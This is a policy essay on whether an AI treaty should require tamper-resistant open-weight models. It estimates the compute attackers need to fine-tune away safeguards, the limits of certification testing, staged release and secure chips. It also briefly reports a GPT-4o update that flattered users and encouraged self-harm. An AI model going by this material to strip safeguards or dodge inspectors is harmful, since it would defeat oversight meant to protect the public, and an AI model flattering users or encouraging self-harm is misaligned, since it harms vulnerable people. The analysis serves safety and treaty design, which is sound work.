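The importance of older models depends on how capable the treaty allows new ones to be. The MIRI draft is meant to freeze general capability. It limits new models to 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Unless training methods improved, a newly permitted model would be weaker than existing open models, and a state would have no reason to attack it. Hardening the new model would reduce its quality for lawful users without making the state's best option, an existing open model, any more expensive.

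Better methods could change this. Suppose the best unhardened open model at the start of the treaty took four times the permitted compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, as in one historical estimate, new models within the limit would catch up in about 15 months. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the highest rate they would catch up in four months. Rahman assumes improvement of only 50% a year under the treaty, based on correspondence with the treaty's drafters, and catching up would then take almost three and a half years. If the ban on research worked perfectly, new models would never catch up. The parties would therefore gain less from a hardening condition if the treaty worked well.

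A treaty could instead license progress. Scher and Thiergart sketch one in which developers may build more capable models if an international body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Permitted models could then overtake the old open ones, and hardening would begin to matter. The increase in the state's cost from hardening a new model would be

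min(C_hardened, C_old) / C_unhardened,

where all three are costs of reaching the same harmful ability. C_hardened and C_unhardened refer to the two versions of the new model, and C_old to the best older one. Suppose hardening makes tampering with the new model 1,000 times as expensive, but a state can get the same result from an old model for 50 times what the unhardened new one would take. The state's cost then rises by a factor of 50. If the old model is just as good a starting point, the cost doesn't rise at all.

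The old, unhardened models would probably start close behind the leading ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but DeepSeek is Chinese and publishes its weights, so the best unhardened open model might not be much further behind when a licensing treaty took effect. The tamper-resistance condition would do little at first and more with each generation of hardened models, provided that no state outside the treaty kept publishing unhardened ones.

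A licensing body would also need to define which models are dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that causes catastrophic harm or helps to build one that does. Taken literally, this could rule out almost any model, because an attacker with enough compute can retrain the weights completely. The body could make the definition usable by counting only modifications that a state could make within B, the compute it can hide.

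### The best case for the condition

The condition looks more effective against a small group than against a state. Suppose a group has one server with eight H100s and a copy of the model compressed to fit in the server's memory. The 300-million-token attack takes about three hours on an unhardened model. A multiplier of 110 raises this to two weeks, and a multiplier of 1,100 raises it to almost five months. The group may have no specialists to find a shortcut and no money for repeated failures. Under the draft, it would also struggle to rent more chips unnoticed, because inspectors would monitor the large data centres.

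Small groups also have fewer alternatives, since they usually cannot order a developer to cooperate or steal a well-guarded checkpoint. Commey models such opportunistic attackers separately from sophisticated ones. In his analysis, they have almost no access to a comparable model without public weights, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit of its abilities. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove ordinary safeguards from open weights, but that these safeguards still deter some opportunistic misuse. The safeguards also make the model somewhat less useful to people who defend against attacks, so their value depends on the size of both effects. A hardened model should deter more misuse than an ordinary one, but it may also be less useful to defenders.

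Even a modest multiplier raises a cheating state's risk of detection somewhat. The programme lasts longer and may need more people or another cluster, each of which gives inspectors another chance to find it. A government that expected severe penalties might care about a few extra percentage points of risk. The added risk would be largest for attacks that already need a lot of compute. In the example with 3 billion tokens, a multiplier of 110 turns 15 hours into 73 days. States without a leading developer would be affected most, particularly under a licensing treaty if the newest models were well ahead of the old ones.

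Tamper resistance could quickly stop working against small groups. A skilled hobbyist who removed a model's protection might publish the altered weights, as people have done with ordinary models, and any group could then download them. A state that removed the protection would want to keep its success secret.

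## Testing a model before release, and other rules a treaty could use

A treaty that let only tamper-resistant models circulate would need someone to decide which models qualify. Before each release, inspectors would have to certify that no attack costing B or less can bring the model to harm level h while keeping its usefulness at u or above. In the earlier notation, they would certify that

C(M; h, u) > B.

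For a treaty, B should be at least the amount of compute that a state can hide.

### Why a passed test is not proof

Inspectors can disprove the claim with one successful attack within the budget, but they cannot prove it, because they can try only some of the possible attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible attack would take too much computing power even for ordinary fine-tuning, since an attacker can vary the learning rate, number of steps, training algorithm and data.

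Statistics can help with part of the problem. If inspectors draw n attacks at random from a known range of methods and settings, and all of them fail, a standard rule of thumb lets them be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the attacks in that range would succeed. Hossain and colleagues make 40 attempts for each pairing of a model with an attack. If 40 randomly drawn attacks all failed, the success rate could still be as high as 7.5%. At that rate, a state drawing from the same range would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed.

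The same rule gives the amount of testing a certificate requires. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so the state's expected cost of success is c/p. Inspectors want that to exceed the state's budget, B, so they must show that p is below c/B. This takes n = 3B/c attempts, all of which must fail. As long as a single attempt costs only a small part of B, the inspectors have to spend about nc = 3B, or three times the state's budget.

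A treaty body could supply enough compute for this. If B is 2.5×10²³ FLOP, which is what 16 hidden H100s can perform in six months, the inspectors would need 7.5×10²³ FLOP. A declared data centre with 1,000 H100s could perform that many in about nine days at the same speed per chip.

The harder problem is that the calculation covers only the range of attacks the inspectors draw from. It leaves out methods nobody has invented yet and methods a state has kept secret. A skilled attacker also learns from failures instead of drawing attacks at random. Inspectors should therefore keep some attacks secret until the developer submits the final weights, so that the developer cannot train the model to resist exactly those attacks.

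### A later attack that is ten times cheaper

Suppose B is again 2.5×10²³ FLOP, and the successful attack that inspectors find with the least compute takes 5×10²³ FLOP, or a year on 16 H100s. The model passes and the developer publishes it. Two years later, a researcher discovers an attack that takes a tenth as much compute, 5×10²² FLOP. A state with the same chips can now complete an attack in five weeks instead of a year. The inspectors measured correctly, but their certificate was false from the day they issued it, because C is the minimum over all attacks, including the one that nobody had found yet.

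Attackers are likely to make this kind of progress, since they can study published weights for years. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can make a model perform well above its advertised level, and that researchers don't yet understand this untapped capability in open-weight models.

Inspectors could require a safety margin, with the cheapest known attack costing several times B. If the cost of attacks fell by a factor of three each year, as the cost of training has historically, a margin of 100 times B would last about four years.

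However, a large margin may be impossible. Because a state could train a comparable model from scratch, tampering with a model at the MIRI draft's limit cannot require much more than 10²⁴ FLOP. With B at 2.5×10²³, the largest possible margin is a factor of about four, which would last 15 months. By then, training from scratch would also take less compute, so the state might no longer need the open model, but the treaty would be no safer.

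A developer can correct a hosted model after a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

### A test built from published practice

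Inspectors could still learn a lot from a good test, and much of what they need to run one already exists. *TamperBench* provides software that runs attacks, searches over their settings and scores the results. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI has rules for deciding what to do with the results.

| Part of the test | Hossain and colleagues | Tse and colleagues |
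|---|---|---|
| Attacks | nine, eight of which retrain the model | eight kinds of tampering, without procedures |
| Budget | 40 attempts per attack, no figure in FLOP | four classes of attacker, no figures |
| Harm | compliance with harmful requests | risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and manipulation |
| Usefulness floor | loss of at most a tenth | not specified |
| Decision | none | release, restrict or suspend |

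A treaty test would start by subjecting the model to a wide range of attacks. Besides fine-tuning and altering activations, Tse and colleagues list pruning (deleting some weights), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), merging the model with another, and distillation. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have rarely tried such methods against hardened models. For the MIRI draft, inspectors would also have to train the model on ordinary mathematics and code, because a state could use that training to build an AI researcher.

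The test should assume an attacker with a state's budget. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one server, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. Even when the main worry is a small group, the largest budget matters because the group could obtain a model that a better-resourced actor has altered. The treaty would have to specify the budget in numbers, including FLOP, staff, time and access to data.

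At least two teams, independent of the developer and of each other, should then search for attacks. Qi and colleagues retested TAR and representation noising, and showed how much outsiders can find even with the developers' own code.

The usefulness floor needs more careful design. Hossain and colleagues measure general ability with a sample of 560 questions. For a model that answers 45% of them correctly, a single measurement has a margin of error of about four percentage points, almost as large as the loss they allow. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces this error. A floor on general knowledge could also lead inspectors to dismiss an attack that gave a state what it wanted, because a state that wants a model for AI research would not mind if it forgot history or law. A treaty should therefore set the floor on the relevant skills instead.

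The harm measure also depends on the treaty. Hossain and colleagues test refusals, although their software can also evaluate models that lack dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They adopt a set of unacceptable outcomes from a companion framework that does include loss of control, but a treaty against superintelligence would need much more detail on how to test for it.

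Tampering tests can reveal more harm than prompts alone, but they give only a lower bound on what someone could extract from a model, because inspectors may miss the worst attack. Tse and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that these tests give "tighter upper bounds".

### Releasing a model in stages

The framework sorts models into three zones. A model belongs in the green zone, where the developer may publish the weights, only if the risk stays acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in the data, the training methods or the tools a model can use.

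Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its servers. It published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations, and this is the only step a developer cannot reverse.

One purpose of such a plan is to give defenders a head start, for example to repair software that the model could help to attack. Commey calculates the chance that they finish in time. If defenders complete their work at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute model at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

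μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)].

With his illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 per year for defenders and λ = 0.95 per year for adversaries, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster adversaries (λ = 4), even a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

Staged access can also show how people misuse a model. A developer could offer fine-tuning on its servers and deliberately accept harmful data, so that users have no reason to disguise what they are doing. Casper and colleagues expect this to show more realistically how the model would be misused after release. But a cheating state would probably stay away, because it loses little by waiting for the weights, and using the service would show the developer what it was trying to do.

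### Who would see the weights

Inspectors need the weights and the model's internal activations to run most of these attacks. Giving them this access before release is risky, because a leaked copy would amount to a release. The MIRI draft gives the Coalition Technical Body access to checkpoints and forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the training facility. Inspectors could run the test attacks under similar rules at the developer's site or in a declared data centre.

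If inspectors succeed in removing a model's protections, they are left with a dangerous model and instructions for making it. They would have to destroy the altered weights and keep the report secret, especially if other public models used the same protection. The test records are sensitive even if the model passes, because an attack that took slightly more than B would be a useful starting point for anyone who later downloads the model.

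National inspectors might also have mixed motives. A government that planned to cheat could keep its best attack to itself, let the model pass, and use the attack after release. Public rewards for successful attacks would make somebody else more likely to report the same weakness first.

The tests themselves could break the treaty, because an attack with 2.5×10²³ FLOP exceeds the draft's limit on post-training. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues may provide a way round this by letting the Coalition Technical Body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Exempted training may exceed even 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and smaller runs above the reporting threshold may receive a presumption of approval.

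The exemption does not mention the separate limit on post-training, so the drafters would need to say that the exemption covers test attacks. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, which would not include a newly invented attack. Each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could block a test by vetoing its exemption.

The treaty also restricts research into better training methods. To test whether a model resists general improvement, inspectors would have to try to improve it, which could mean doing the research the treaty is meant to stop. Tests for specific harms such as biological weapons mostly avoid this conflict, because the inspectors would be restoring or adding knowledge that already exists.

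### Four other rules

A treaty could control modified models in other ways, with or without a tamper-resistance condition.

| Rule | What it stops | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistance condition | cheap retraining for the harms it covers | tests with a state's budget | someone finds a cheaper attack |
| Compute cap on post-training | large modifications | ways to find hidden chips | small runs and hidden clusters |
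| Hosted access only | retraining without the provider's knowledge | secure servers and a trusted provider | theft, distillation or a government order |
| Weights confined to approved chips | use that breaks the chips' rules | new chips, a registry and inspections | one broken device leaks the weights |
| Capability ceiling for open release | release of models that are too easy to make dangerous | tests of finished models | hidden abilities and later methods |

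Tamper resistance works best alongside a cap on post-training compute. A protection that multiplies the compute an attack needs can push the attack over the cap, so that a state must break the rules and risk discovery to carry it out. Without a cap, the state only has to use more compute. A cap alone doesn't stop attacks small enough to fit under it. The combination works only against changes that a protection can resist, and current protections can't resist general improvement of the model.

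If developers may offer only hosted access, a state has no public weights to retrain, and the provider can monitor its customers. But Commey notes that the provider may see users' private data, exclude some users through its prices or rules, and gain a great deal of control. Adversaries can also steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through intermediaries.

Tamper resistance adds little protection to a model offered only through hosted access. It could slow down a thief who stole the hardened weights, but a thief or a government would take the unhardened checkpoint instead if they could get it.

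Casper and colleagues discuss an intermediate option in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. The constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes with large models.

### Confining weights to approved chips

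Special hardware could let people run a model on their own premises without being able to copy it freely. *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes devices with an extra processor that checks what the main chip is doing and a sealed enclosure that disables the device if someone tries to open it. The devices could refuse to send a model's weights to any unapproved device, creating a "logical wall" around the approved ones. They could also block large training runs unless the user had permission.

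This would still let the hospital in the earlier example keep its patient records on site and perhaps fine-tune the model within the permitted limits. In principle, the devices could also add up successive training runs on the same weights, something the MIRI draft has no explicit rule for. But the hospital would need approved hardware, and people without it could neither run the model nor inspect its weights. Casper and colleagues therefore do not count such a release as open-weight in the usual sense.

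The system would also take a long time to build. Countries would have to agree on a design that none of them could secretly weaken. They would also have to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and inspect a random selection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a state working in secret, plus more time to produce new chips or retrofit old ones.

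A large training project would require many compromised devices, but a single one may be enough to extract a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Random inspections after delivery and records of when a device was switched off would also help. Still, the protection has to work on every device, because once the weights are extracted from one, no chip can enforce the rules on them.

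Tamper resistance would clearly be useful here as a backup. If the weights leaked, a hardened model would be harder to misuse on ordinary chips than an unhardened one. But the attacker would already have defeated a secure device, and would probably also have the skill to attack the model's protection. The backup would be more useful if the attacker then published the weights and less capable groups obtained them.

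Hardware also cannot distinguish the software firm from the state. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about malicious use, which depends on what people do with the results of a computation, not on the computation itself. A rule that blocked large training runs would stop both the firm and the state, unless inspectors exempted the firm.

### A capability ceiling

Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute rather than abilities because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. That difficulty matters less for a ceiling on the abilities of openly released models, since inspectors can test the finished model before anyone publishes it. The ceiling would have to apply to what the model can do after tampering, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

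Stated this way, the ceiling and the tamper-resistance condition require the same test, in which inspectors check whether any attack within B can bring the model to harm level h with usefulness u. A model can pass because it is too weak for an attack within B to make it dangerous, or because its developer has hardened it. A treaty could therefore set the limit without mentioning hardening and let developers choose how to meet it.

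Tamper resistance would then help somewhat more capable models pass. But a pass would be less reliable for a hardened model than for a weak one, because researchers know less about the cheapest attacks on a new protection. Inspectors could allow for this by requiring a larger margin for models that rely on hardening, within the limit that training from scratch sets.

A ceiling could also account for existing open models. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new release with what people can already get, since a model that adds no new abilities adds little risk. They also warn that small increases can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable. A treaty would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the latest public model.

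### The dispute over restricting open release

Tse and colleagues favour tamper resistance as one of several layers, alongside filtered training data, staged release and monitoring by the platforms that host models. They consider data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but not a complete one. They say external filters also help to prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled users, even though anyone with the weights can switch them off. Casper and colleagues call for more work on tamper-resistant training, though they say it is unclear whether it can meaningfully hinder misuse. Some attacks on models that resist thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

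This is a good reason to encourage developers to use the methods, but a weaker reason for a treaty to require them. Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons, and a state with good engineers and a hidden computing cluster might defeat several at once.

People who reject restrictions on open release argue that restrictions mainly hurt those who follow the rules. Commey models part of this argument mathematically. Under his illustrative rates, after a year without access to a new model, 61% of sophisticated adversaries would have found an adequate substitute, compared with 50% of defenders, so withholding the model would leave a larger share of defenders without one. Meta's case for its Llama models is largely commercial and includes lower costs and not having to depend on one supplier. Commey finds that the claim about security still needs evidence, since extra users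 add protection only if they deploy it.

Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and does not conclude that developers should always release. Open weights with ordinary safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, open release after a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when he widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. Controlled access did best when misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

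His argument is stronger against withholding a model than against hardening it for named harms, because defenders would still receive the hardened model, though with somewhat lower quality. If the condition blocked general improvement, defenders could no longer adapt the model to their own software and networks, and his argument against hardening would be much stronger.

Both sides rely on quantities that few people have measured. Commey suggests that anyone reviewing a release should estimate how soon each group would find a substitute, how much capability the release would add, and how many users would gain access for the first time. A treaty body could collect some of this evidence during a staged release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.
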